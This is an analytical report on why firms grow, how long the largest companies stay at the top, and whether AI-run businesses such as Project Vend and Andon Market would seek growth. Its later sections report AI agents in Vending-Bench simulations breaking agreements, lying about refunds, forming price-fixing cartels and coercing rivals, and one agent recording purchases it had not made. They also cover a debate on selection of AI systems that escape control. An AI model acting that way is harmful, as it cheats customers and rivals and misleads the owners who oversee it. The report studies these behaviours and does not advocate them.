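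An inefficient firm can still protect itself by buying challengers, as long as it has profits to defend. But these purchases can also attract more challengers, because people may start companies in the hope that the market leader will buy them out. Drug projects are unusually easy to buy because a patent covers most of their value. By contrast, a baker who sells his shop can open another nearby unless he has agreed not to.

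### What works against large firms

Large firms also face dangers that small ones do not, such as a forced break-up. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies, and in 1984 the telephone company AT&T gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies. But such cases are rare. A judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft in 2000, and an appeal court overturned the order the next year. The separated companies can also recombine. Two of Standard Oil's successors merged to form ExxonMobil, and one of the seven regional telephone companies later bought AT&T and took its name.

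Rules that apply only above a certain size affect many more firms. In France, many labour laws, including a duty to set up a works council, start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) estimated from the large number of French firms just below this threshold that the rules act like a 2.3% tax on labour.

Suppose each employee costs €30,000 a year. A firm that hires its fiftieth employee pays that person's €30,000 plus another €34,500 because the rules now cover all 50 employees. Many firms would rather stay at 49. A manager who wanted growth for its own sake would hire the fiftieth person anyway, and the firm would have higher costs than a rival that stopped at 49.

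Garicano and colleagues found that small firms gained the most from the rules, which only large firms have to follow. Regulation can also favour large firms, because a fixed cost such as paperwork takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue.

Some firms have tried to avoid the rules for very large financial institutions. Acharya and colleagues report that the insurer MetLife successfully sued to avoid being classified as one and that General Electric reorganized to become smaller. Critics of the reforms had expected companies to want to be on the official list of these institutions, because lenders would take it as a promise of rescue. Some companies' share prices did rise when regulators added them to the list, which is some evidence for the critics' view.

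Bureaucracy is a less visible disadvantage of size. In 1967 Oliver Williamson pointed out that instructions and information are partly lost at each level of a hierarchy. Suppose each manager supervises ten people and 5% of the head office's intentions are lost at each level. A company with 1,000 employees needs three levels and keeps 86% of what was intended, while a company with 100,000 needs five and keeps 77%. In this example, a hundredfold increase in size reduces the company's effectiveness by about a tenth. That is a real handicap, but a modest saving on supplies could offset it.

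Large firms also find it harder to reward people for their own work. In a 1994 study of American engineers, Todd Zenger found that small firms tied pay more closely to performance and attracted engineers of higher ability. The low rate of patenting among leading Italian firms may have similar causes, although a firm protected by politicians also has less need to innovate.

### How long size can keep an inefficient firm open

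All three protections depend on people outside the firm. A rescue depends on the government in office, and cheap borrowing depends on what lenders expect that government to do. Political connections depend on voters, who can remove a mayor. Market power depends on competition authorities, on whether customers can find an alternative, and on whether the owners of promising rivals are willing to sell.

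Even without outside help, a large firm is less likely than a small one to close after a single bad year, because its sales vary less from year to year. This protects it against bad luck but not against high costs. Suppose a company with 500 shops has annual losses equal to 2% of its sales and reserves worth 40% of its sales. It will run out of money in 20 years. A single shop with the same proportions will also last 20 years on average, because its losses and reserves are both 500 times smaller. Luck might close the shop in the fifth year or keep it open until the fortieth, while the company will close in about the twentieth.

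A large firm in decline can survive longer by selling buildings and divisions or by borrowing against them, as General Motors did for years. But each sale makes it smaller, so an organization that survives this way is no longer growing. An inefficient organization can maintain both its size and its independence only if its customers, lenders or government keep covering its losses.

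## How long do the largest companies stay at the top?

If rescues, connections and market power protect big companies, the biggest should be hard to displace. Yet many consultants and business journalists believe that large companies now last much less time than they used to. Their main evidence is turnover in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American listed companies. A committee chooses the members and replaces each company that leaves.

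The McKinsey consultants Foster and Kaplan made the claim popular in 2001 with their book *Creative Destruction*. They calculated that about 1.5% of the companies in the S&P 500's predecessor left each year in the 1920s and 1930s, so a new member could expect to stay for more than 65 years. In 1998 turnover in the S&P 500 was close to 10%, which implied a stay of ten years. They predicted that the average stay would be about ten years at the end of 2020, and that only about 100 of the companies in the index when they wrote would last into the 2020s.

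### From turnover to tenure

These figures come from a simple formula:

average tenure = companies on the list / companies replaced each year

Average tenure on a list of companies can be calculated from the number that leave each year, without observing how long any company stayed. If 25 companies leave a list of 500 each year, the average tenure is 20 years. The consultancy Innosight gives an average tenure of 61 years for the S&P 500 in 1958. But the index began with 90 companies in 1926 and grew to 500 only in 1957, so no member could have been in it for more than 32 years. The 61-year figure means that about eight companies were leaving each year.

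The formula exaggerates changes when turnover is low. An increase from 8 to 15 replacements a year cuts average tenure from 61 years to 33. An increase of the same size, from 25 to 32, cuts it only from 20 years to 16.

A merger wave can also sharply lower the figure for average tenure. Suppose 20 companies normally leave each year, for an average tenure of 25 years. If other companies buy an extra 30 members in one boom year, the figure falls to ten years, then returns to 25 the next year. Analysts often use a seven-year average to smooth out such jumps, but then the boom year lowers the figure to about 21 years for seven years in a row.

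### What happened to the forecasts

Innosight has repeated the calculation every few years. In 2016 it forecast an average tenure of 14 years by 2026. In 2018 it forecast 12 years by 2027, according to a summary reproduced in a blog post by DSC (2018). Innosight was more cautious in its 2021 forecast, which appears in Huron's *Creative Destruction*.

| Forecast | Average tenure | Replacements a year needed |
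|---|---|---|
| Foster and Kaplan, 2001 | 10 years by 2020 | 50 |
| Innosight, 2016 | 14 years by 2026 | 36 |
| Innosight, 2018 | 12 years by 2027 | 42 |
| Innosight, 2021 | 15–20 years during the 2020s | 25–33 |

The S&P 500 committee replaced 20 companies in 2018, 20 in 2019 and 18 in 2020. Statista's *Average company lifespan on Standard and Poor's 500 Index* puts average tenure in 2020 at just over 21 years, more than twice what Foster and Kaplan predicted. They had extrapolated from the late 1990s, when turnover was at a record high.

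Data since then are patchier. Breakingviews' *Rare S&P 500 stasis reflects key investing tenet* (2025) gives an average of 25 replacements a year. Cryptopolitan's *S&P 500 sees declining company stability with average tenure under 20 years* quotes a Goldman Sachs note from January 2026, which estimates that 20% of the index turns over every five years. That rate implies an average tenure of about 23 years, not the under 20 in the article's title. Both figures are long-run averages, so turnover could be higher now, but it would have to be roughly 50% higher for the 14-year forecast to come true.

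The average time companies stay in the S&P 500 fell between the 1960s and 1990. Since then, published estimates have moved up and down, from 20 years in 1990 to 18 in 2012, 24 in 2016 and 21 in 2020. *Average tenure of companies in the S&P 500 index keeps declining* (2026), a chart from the investment firm Apollo, shows 20, 18 and then 15 years for 2026. It leaves out the 2016 and 2020 estimates, and its sources date from 2021 or earlier, so the 15 is a forecast.

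Innosight also overestimated how many companies would leave the index. In 2012 it warned that 75% of the index would change by 2027 at the current rate of turnover, according to Value Investing World (2014). It then estimated average tenure at 18 years, which implies about 28 replacements a year. At that rate, only about 58% of the original members would have gone after 15 years, because some of the companies leaving would be newcomers. Its 2018 forecast that half the index would change in ten years was too high for the same reason, since an average tenure of 24 years implies 35%. *The S&P 500 experiences a ton of turnover* (Ro, 2024) quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that turnover has averaged 36% a decade since 1980.

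### Leaving an index is rarely death

Most companies that leave the S&P 500 do so because of a merger or a similar event. *Quarterly Changes May Not Be Constant* (Preston, 2025) counts nearly 800 changes since 1995 and attributes about 70% of departures to such events. More often than not, the buyer is in the index too, according to *Companies Dying Faster* (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2013), a reply to Foster. Hess and Ansys, for example, left in 2025 because Chevron and Synopsys, both members, bought them, so their oil fields and software stayed in the index.

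Other companies leave the S&P 500 because they have shrunk relative to the rest. In October 2025 the used-car dealer CarMax lost its place to Solstice Advance Materials, a business that the industrial group Honeywell was spinning off (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *Solstice Advance Materials and Qnity Electronics Set to Join S&P 500*, 2025). CarMax moved to an index of smaller companies and stayed in business. Solstice counted as a newcomer, although its business had already been in the index as part of Honeywell.

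If 25 companies leave each year, 30% of them for reasons other than mergers and similar events, then seven or eight a year lose their place through decline, failure or the committee's choice. At that rate, a company that avoided mergers could expect to stay for about 67 years. This estimate is rough because some of the acquired companies would soon have dropped out anyway.

Few of those seven or eight fail outright. The Acquirer's Multiple (2020) reprints the conclusions of a study by the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin and colleagues, who classed about a third of removals as failures, meaning companies with poor shareholder returns and below-average returns on investment. Many of these companies still traded. The study also found that turnover in the index comes in waves and follows merger activity more closely than innovation.

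Foster and Kaplan knew that stronger companies would absorb most of the departing ones, but they called this "death nonetheless" and blamed it on slowness to change. The British evidence on takeovers doesn't support that explanation. Singh found that profitability hardly distinguished acquired companies from those that stayed independent.

The committee's discretion also affects turnover. Preston explains that the committee does not automatically remove a member that no longer meets the entry criteria, and in June 2025 it passed over 27 companies that did meet them. Some of the stability since 2000 may therefore come from the committee's slowness to change the membership.

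### The Fortune 500

Fortune ranks American companies by revenue, but it has changed which companies are eligible. *What Does Fortune 500 Turnover Mean?* (Stangler and Arbesman, 2012) reports a median turnover of 29 companies a year between 1955 and 1993, when the list included only industrial firms. Fortune admitted banks, insurers, retailers and other service companies in 1994, and the median from 1995 to 2011 was 39. Dividing the list's 500 places by these medians gives an average stay of about 17 years in the first period and 13 in the second. The broader list gives companies more rivals that can overtake them, but turnover had been rising since 1980, so the new rules don't account for all of the change.

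Stangler and Arbesman also found that the same companies often leave and come back. Over about 50 years, 248 companies had entered and left twice, and one had done so 14 times. To see how much this can distort the average, suppose 460 companies never leave a list of 500, while a different set of companies fills the other 40 places each year. The formula would give an average tenure of 12.5 years, but no company's tenure would be close to that.

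Of the companies on the 1955 Fortune 500, 52 were still there in 2020. If every company had been equally likely to leave, and turnover had stayed at 39 a year until 2020, only about six would have remained. So a core of large companies was much less likely to drop out than the yearly turnover suggests, while companies near the bottom often joined and left.

In *Destructing the Creative Destruction Myth* (Mind Matters, 2021), Gary Smith and Jeffrey Funk compared the 100 largest companies on the list in 1955 and 2020. Only 17 of the 1955 group remained in 2020, but start-ups had not pushed the others out. The average age of the top 100 had risen from 63 years to 100. If the 17 survivors were of average age in 1955, the 83 newcomers were on average about 94 years old in 2020.

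Smith and Funk attribute most of the turnover to mergers, foreign competition and the shift from manufacturing to services. They do not mention that Fortune changed its rules, which in 1955 excluded banks, insurers and retailers of any size. In 2020, 54 of the top 100 were in finance, health care, retail and other sectors that had no companies in the 1955 top 100, but part of this shift came from the rule change. Even if every industrial company had kept its size, about half would have lost their places to service companies. The rule change also raised the average age of the top 100, since many of the banks and insurers date from the nineteenth century.

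### Leaders since 2000

Studies of individual industries also suggest that leading firms were least secure around 2000. Diego Comin and Thomas Philippon found in 2005 that the leading firms in American industries were much more likely to lose their position within a few years than they had been in the 1970s. James Bessen and colleagues later studied a longer period and found that the risk of displacement rose for several decades from 1970, then fell sharply after 2000. They link much of the fall to leaders' heavy spending on software, though firms that were already secure may have had more money to spend.

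Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) found in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* that the share of assets and sales held by the top American businesses rose persistently over a century. The increase was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. David Autor and colleagues also found rising concentration in census data from 1982 to 2012.

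Rising concentration does not show that the same companies stay on top. If a country's four largest bakery companies sell 40% of its bread in 1980 and the four largest sell 60% in 2020, concentration has risen even if no company is in both groups. In the American data, concentration rose both while leading companies were becoming less secure in their positions and later while they were becoming more secure.

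### Position and existence

The safest way to measure persistence is to count how many companies on an old list are still on it decades later. This avoids the problem of companies that leave and return. The table gives the constant yearly rate of loss that would produce each of four such counts.

| Original list | Period | Share on the list at the end | Yearly loss | Time for half to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
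| Forbes, 100 largest by assets | 1917–1987 | 18% | 2.4% | 28 years |
| Fortune, 100 largest by revenue | 1955–2020 | 17% | 2.7% | 25 years |
| Fortune 500 | 1955–2020 | 10% | 3.4% | 20 years |
| S&P 500 | 1957–1997 | 15% | 4.7% | 15 years |

The Forbes and Fortune lists of 100 companies lost members at nearly the same rate, although one period began 38 years after the other and Fortune changed its rules partway through. This is hard to reconcile with a collapse in the lifespan of large companies. However, the two periods overlap, and Forbes and Fortune measured size differently.

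None of the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 in 1977 was still among the ten largest in 2026, according to S&P Global.

Large companies tend to survive for longer than they stay at the top. Of the 100 companies on the 1917 Forbes list, 39 still existed in 1987, but only 18 were still among the largest 100. Listed companies in general disappear at a rate of 7% a year, which would leave less than one in 100 after 70 years. The comparison is loose, because the two studies cover different periods and may treat merged companies differently, but the gap is so wide that very large companies almost certainly last longer than ordinary listed ones. This could be because size protects them or because they became large by being strong.

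Foster and Kaplan calculate that the 18 companies that kept their position earned investors a return 20% below the market's, and only General Electric and Kodak beat the market. Of the 74 original S&P 500 members that remained in 1997, 12 outperformed the index. We would expect this if managers kept companies large at their owners' expense, but it could also arise because the survivors exclude companies whose owners sold them at a high premium.

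Foster and Kaplan advised companies to create and close businesses as fast as the market does. The publisher's description of their 2001 book names Enron among the companies that were succeeding at this, but Enron went bankrupt in December of that year.

Most large companies disappear through mergers, and the buyers keep their activity. For selection by expansion, this matters as much as how long companies last. Growth-seekers could gain from mergers even if few of them last, provided they do more of the buying. But the example economy also rests on the assumption that surviving growth-seekers outgrow other firms for 50 years. At the rates in the table, only 25–30% of the 100 largest companies would still be in the top 100 after 50 years.

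## Does the evidence apply to organizations run by AI?

No AI-run organization has existed long enough to show whether it would outgrow its rivals for decades. The last of the five premises, that the other four hold when AI systems run the organization, therefore rests mostly on inference. For each finding about human-run firms, we can ask what caused it and whether the same cause would affect an AI-run firm.

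### Limits that come from human managers

Of the limits on firm growth, AI would probably loosen the Penrose effect most. This limit arises because managers have to train newcomers. A company can copy an AI manager in minutes, along with its notes on suppliers and customers, so the manager of a new shop could start with the records from every existing shop.

Adding copies of the same model brings no new judgement, though. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a snack shop where an AI chief executive supervised an AI shopkeeper based on the same model. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots.

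AI managers can also run out of attention. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, had an agent take orders from about 25 journalists before a conference. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before. Sharing the work among several copies might have helped, but they would have had to coordinate.

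Cash limits the growth of an AI-run firm as it does any other firm's. The earlier bakery, which spends 90p per £1 of sales and waits a quarter for its money, can grow by about 52% a year without borrowing. If AI cut its costs to 80p, it could grow by 25% a quarter, or 144% a year. But if rival bakeries used the same AI systems and cut their prices, the bakery would have to cut its own, and both its margin and the rate at which it could grow without borrowing would fall again.

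Easy copying could also weaken premise 1, which requires lasting differences between organizations. Human firms differ partly because each employs different people. If most bakery companies were managed by one of the same two or three AI models, their decisions would probably be more alike, and luck would explain even more of the differences in their growth. They might also fail together, because agents based on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons, as Anthropic points out.

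Managerial theories attribute growth-seeking to managers' pay, promotion and prestige, none of which an AI manager receives. Any preference it had for growth would have to come from its instructions, its training or selection. In Marris's model, managers can over-expand because removing them through a takeover is expensive. Owners could replace an AI manager cheaply without a takeover, so it could over-expand only until they noticed the waste.

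The table applies the same question to other findings. The last column is inference.

| Finding about human firms | Main cause | With AI managers |
|---|---|---|
| New firms fail more often | Staff are learning their jobs, and customers don't know the firm | Copied managers already know the job, but the firm still has to win customers |
| Older firms grow more slowly | They have reached an efficient size, and many owners want nothing bigger | The efficient size may rise, but owners may still want nothing bigger |
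| Small firms close when their owners retire | People own them | No change while people own the firm |
| Large firms lose instructions between levels | People misunderstand or ignore them | Probably fewer levels and smaller losses |
| Many French firms stop at 49 employees | Labour laws count employees | A firm with few employees stays exempt however much it sells, unless the law changes |
| Governments rescue large firms | Their failure would hurt lenders or destroy jobs | Less reason to rescue a firm with few employees, but no change for a large bank |

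### What AI-run businesses have done so far

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up the snack shop in its San Francisco office in 2025 with Andon Labs. In the first phase, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius chose the products, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius was to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

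The shop lost money. Claudius did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also said it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

In the second phase, newer Claude models had better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. But people still restocked the shelves and stopped the agents from making bad deals, including a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 American law. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a similar machine at the Wall Street Journal went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away its stock.

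These businesses were tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines with total sales of just over $14,000.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund claims. A model's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a skilled person could finish with about $63,000. According to Vending Times (2026), Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, averaged $11,182, about 18% of that estimate.

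This is hard to reconcile with a remark by Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson. He told Fortune that he didn't think people could do much better than AI at running the office vending machine. The office machine was easier to run, though, at least in the first phase, when Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler. Petersson accepts that AI does better in simpler businesses, and he also promotes the idea of AI-run companies.

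In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs legally employs. After 13 days, a post under Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, said revenue was growing but acknowledged that novelty would not keep the shop open for three years.

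Five months after the opening, just over $60,000 was left and the shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs had paid Anthropic for the AI, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna had estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even (bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*), but it took in only about $130 a day.

The shop's real loss is probably larger than the $40,000 missing from its budget. Rent of $7,500 a month and the AI fees come to about $57,500 over five months. The shop spent the missing $40,000 and its $20,000 of revenue, which would leave only about $2,500 for stock, decoration and wages, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of the costs separately.

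Luna is also not fully independent. Andon Labs stepped in several times when Luna did not follow employment law. One clerk told a reporter it was almost as if he ran the shop himself and the AI had a checklist. A second Andon Labs business, a café in Sweden, passed an inspection by the country's labour authorities.

There may be many more AI-run businesses, but the evidence is poor. Noqta's *Autonomous AI Companies* (2026), a software company's blog post, reports that a start-up called Polsia raised $30 million with one employee and a set of AI agents. It also reports that another, NanoCorp, has launched 11,000 autonomous companies and has yearly revenue of $800,000, or about $73 per company launched. The post does not give the number that have closed. NanoCorp's records could be valuable because they would cover more companies than the Barclays start-up group.

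### Have any of them sought growth?

None of these businesses clearly pursued growth at its owners' expense. The AI chief executive in Project Vend came closest in the language it used. It set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, when the shop had taken about $2,650, and told Claudius to "Build the empire." But Anthropic had given it a tool for setting targets, and in the same message it banned profit margins below 50%. Anthropic chose to add the new machines in New York and London because staff there had asked for them.

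The models behaved more aggressively in the simulations. In one set, Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the models could email one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six simulations. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 moved into wholesaling without being told to and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, another Claude model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and, in other simulations, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

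This is evidence that models will try to control their rivals when doing so is profitable, which is a way to gain market power. It is weak evidence of growth-seeking, because Vending-Bench scores models only on the cash they have left after one year. A model that kept buying machines that couldn't earn back their price by the end of the year would score lower.

It is also unclear whether ruthlessness increases earnings. Petersson has said that more ruthless models earned more in tests. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, another post about the simulation, reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. But it may have earned less because it wrote about five times as much reasoning and so had to compress its memory more than twice as often.

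### Has failure removed any of them?

Selection by failure requires unsuccessful organizations to disappear and successful ones, or copies of them, to take their place. But Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and better tools after it lost money, and Andon Labs opened a shop with a much larger budget after the Wall Street Journal's machine went bankrupt. If that shop, Andon Market, keeps losing $8,000 a month, its money will run out in the spring of 2027, long before the lease ends. KTVU reports, however, that the owners plan to switch to newer models as they come out, in the hope that one will make a profit.

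In each case, people studied the failure and changed the design. That can improve AI-run businesses much faster than selection could, but the owners still choose the goal.

In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to AI agents. If thousands of owners used it and copied the instructions of the most successful businesses, conditions would be closer to those in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, where researchers replaced each bankrupt copy of Claude with a variant of a profitable one.

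### Do AI-run organizations keep their goals?

Premise 4, that organizations keep and copy the tendency to seek growth, looks easiest to meet when AI runs the firm, because an owner can copy a model and its written instructions exactly.

So far, the goals and habits of AI-run businesses have been less stable than this suggests. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the lateness policy it had written. Claudius likewise went back to giving discounts. Both AIs failed to keep to their own earlier decisions, although their models and main instructions may have stayed the same.

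Upgrades are a bigger problem for premise 4. In Andon Labs' simulations, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed cartels, lied about refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. The next model, Fable 5, again tried to control a rival through its supplies. An owner who upgrades may therefore lose the behaviour even if the instructions stay the same. Refusing to upgrade would preserve the behaviour, but the owner may then fall behind rivals with better models.

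Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, compares a firm's routines to genes, but notes that routines operate within rules that people have designed. Exact copying helps a growth-seeking trait spread only if the people who design those rules allow it to spread.

### Firms that use AI

There is much more evidence on ordinary firms that have adopted AI. Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson (2024) used CVs and job adverts to estimate how many employees of listed American companies had AI skills between 2010 and 2018. When one company's share of these employees rose by one standard deviation more than another's, its sales grew by about 20% more and its employment by about 18% more over the eight years. The growth came mainly from new products rather than lower costs, and was strongest among companies that were already large.

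Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first, especially older ones. Those that had adopted it before 2017 grew faster later, but this result covers only factories that survived, so it may exaggerate the benefit. The study does not show that AI makes firms less likely to fail.

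A firm that uses AI is also different from one run by AI. A bakery company might use AI to forecast demand and design new cakes, while its chief executive still decides how many shops to open and its owners still decide how much profit to take out. The chief executive's ambitions, and the owners' limits on them, would be the same as before. The adoption studies support the narrower claim that AI can help a firm find new things to sell. That advantage might disappear if every rival had the same AI.

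### Who decides which systems succeed?

Hendrycks expects competition between companies to favour selfish AI systems. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet his three conditions for natural selection, but deny that this makes the systems selfish. *The Selfish Machine* explains that the same conditions held for dogs, and breeders made most dogs friendly by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. On this view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and for AI that is still developers, customers and regulators, who want obedient and helpful systems. Competition can strengthen this preference, as it did in aviation, where an airline with a reputation for danger loses passengers.

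The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels object that developers are only the first to select AI systems. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their argument that platforms may later favour systems that hold users' attention, criminals may favour systems that are good at attacks, and markets may favour speed over safety. Anyone can copy and modify a published model, so no single breeder is in charge. They add that farmers selected animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which did not affect how easy the animals were to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could make them harder to control.

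Boudry replies that selection by many people with different tastes is still selective breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred plants and animals without a central plan and produced great variety. A system that someone has bred to be addictive serves that person's purposes, as a cigarette does. He also notes that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. He agrees that systems which copied themselves outside human control would be dangerous, because attempts to remove them would favour the ones hardest to remove. Even then, he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not a permanent victory for the machines.

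Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. This argument is about what to do while the risk is uncertain, and it gives no reason to think the risk is more likely.

Boudry's reply works better against rebellious AI than against growth-seeking companies. A company can seek growth without any AI system escaping control. Suppose the human chief executive of a listed bakery company, whose pay rises with the company's size, chooses among several AI managers. He might pick the one that opens the most shops, even if the extra shops lose money. The AI would obey him, and the shareholders would still lose money. As Boudry says, a human breeder would have produced the trait, but that breeder would be the chief executive, not the shareholders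 whose money was at stake.

Selection can also favour expansionist agents within each company while favouring companies that have fewer of them. Suppose two companies each run 100 AI agents. In the first, 20 agents push for expansion whenever they can, and in the second, 60 do. Managers in both companies copy these agents 20% more often than the others, but the first company serves its customers better and grows to 120 agents, while the second shrinks to 80. The share of expansionist agents rises from 20% to 23% in the first company and from 60% to 64% in the second, but across both companies it falls from 40% to 39.6%.

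Harré uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to separate selection within companies from selection between them. In the example, the first raises the share of expansionist agents by 3.6 percentage points, and the second lowers it by 4.0. Müller and colleagues could therefore be right about what happens inside companies even if customers favoured the less expansionist company.

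How often developers step in also matters. Suppose 1% of the AI managers on the market seek growth for its own sake, and they spread 20% faster than the others in each round of copying. After 25 rounds they would make up 49% of all managers. But if owners replaced all their managers with newly trained ones every five rounds, and 1% of each new batch sought growth, the growth-seeking share would never rise above about 2.5%. Frequent replacement would protect owners in this example only if they also replaced the instructions that had spread from firm to firm.

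Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell human-controlled breeding from open evolution. For AI-run companies, one possible measure is how many times instructions pass from one company to another before a person chooses among them. In Project Vend and at Andon Market, people have made that choice every time.
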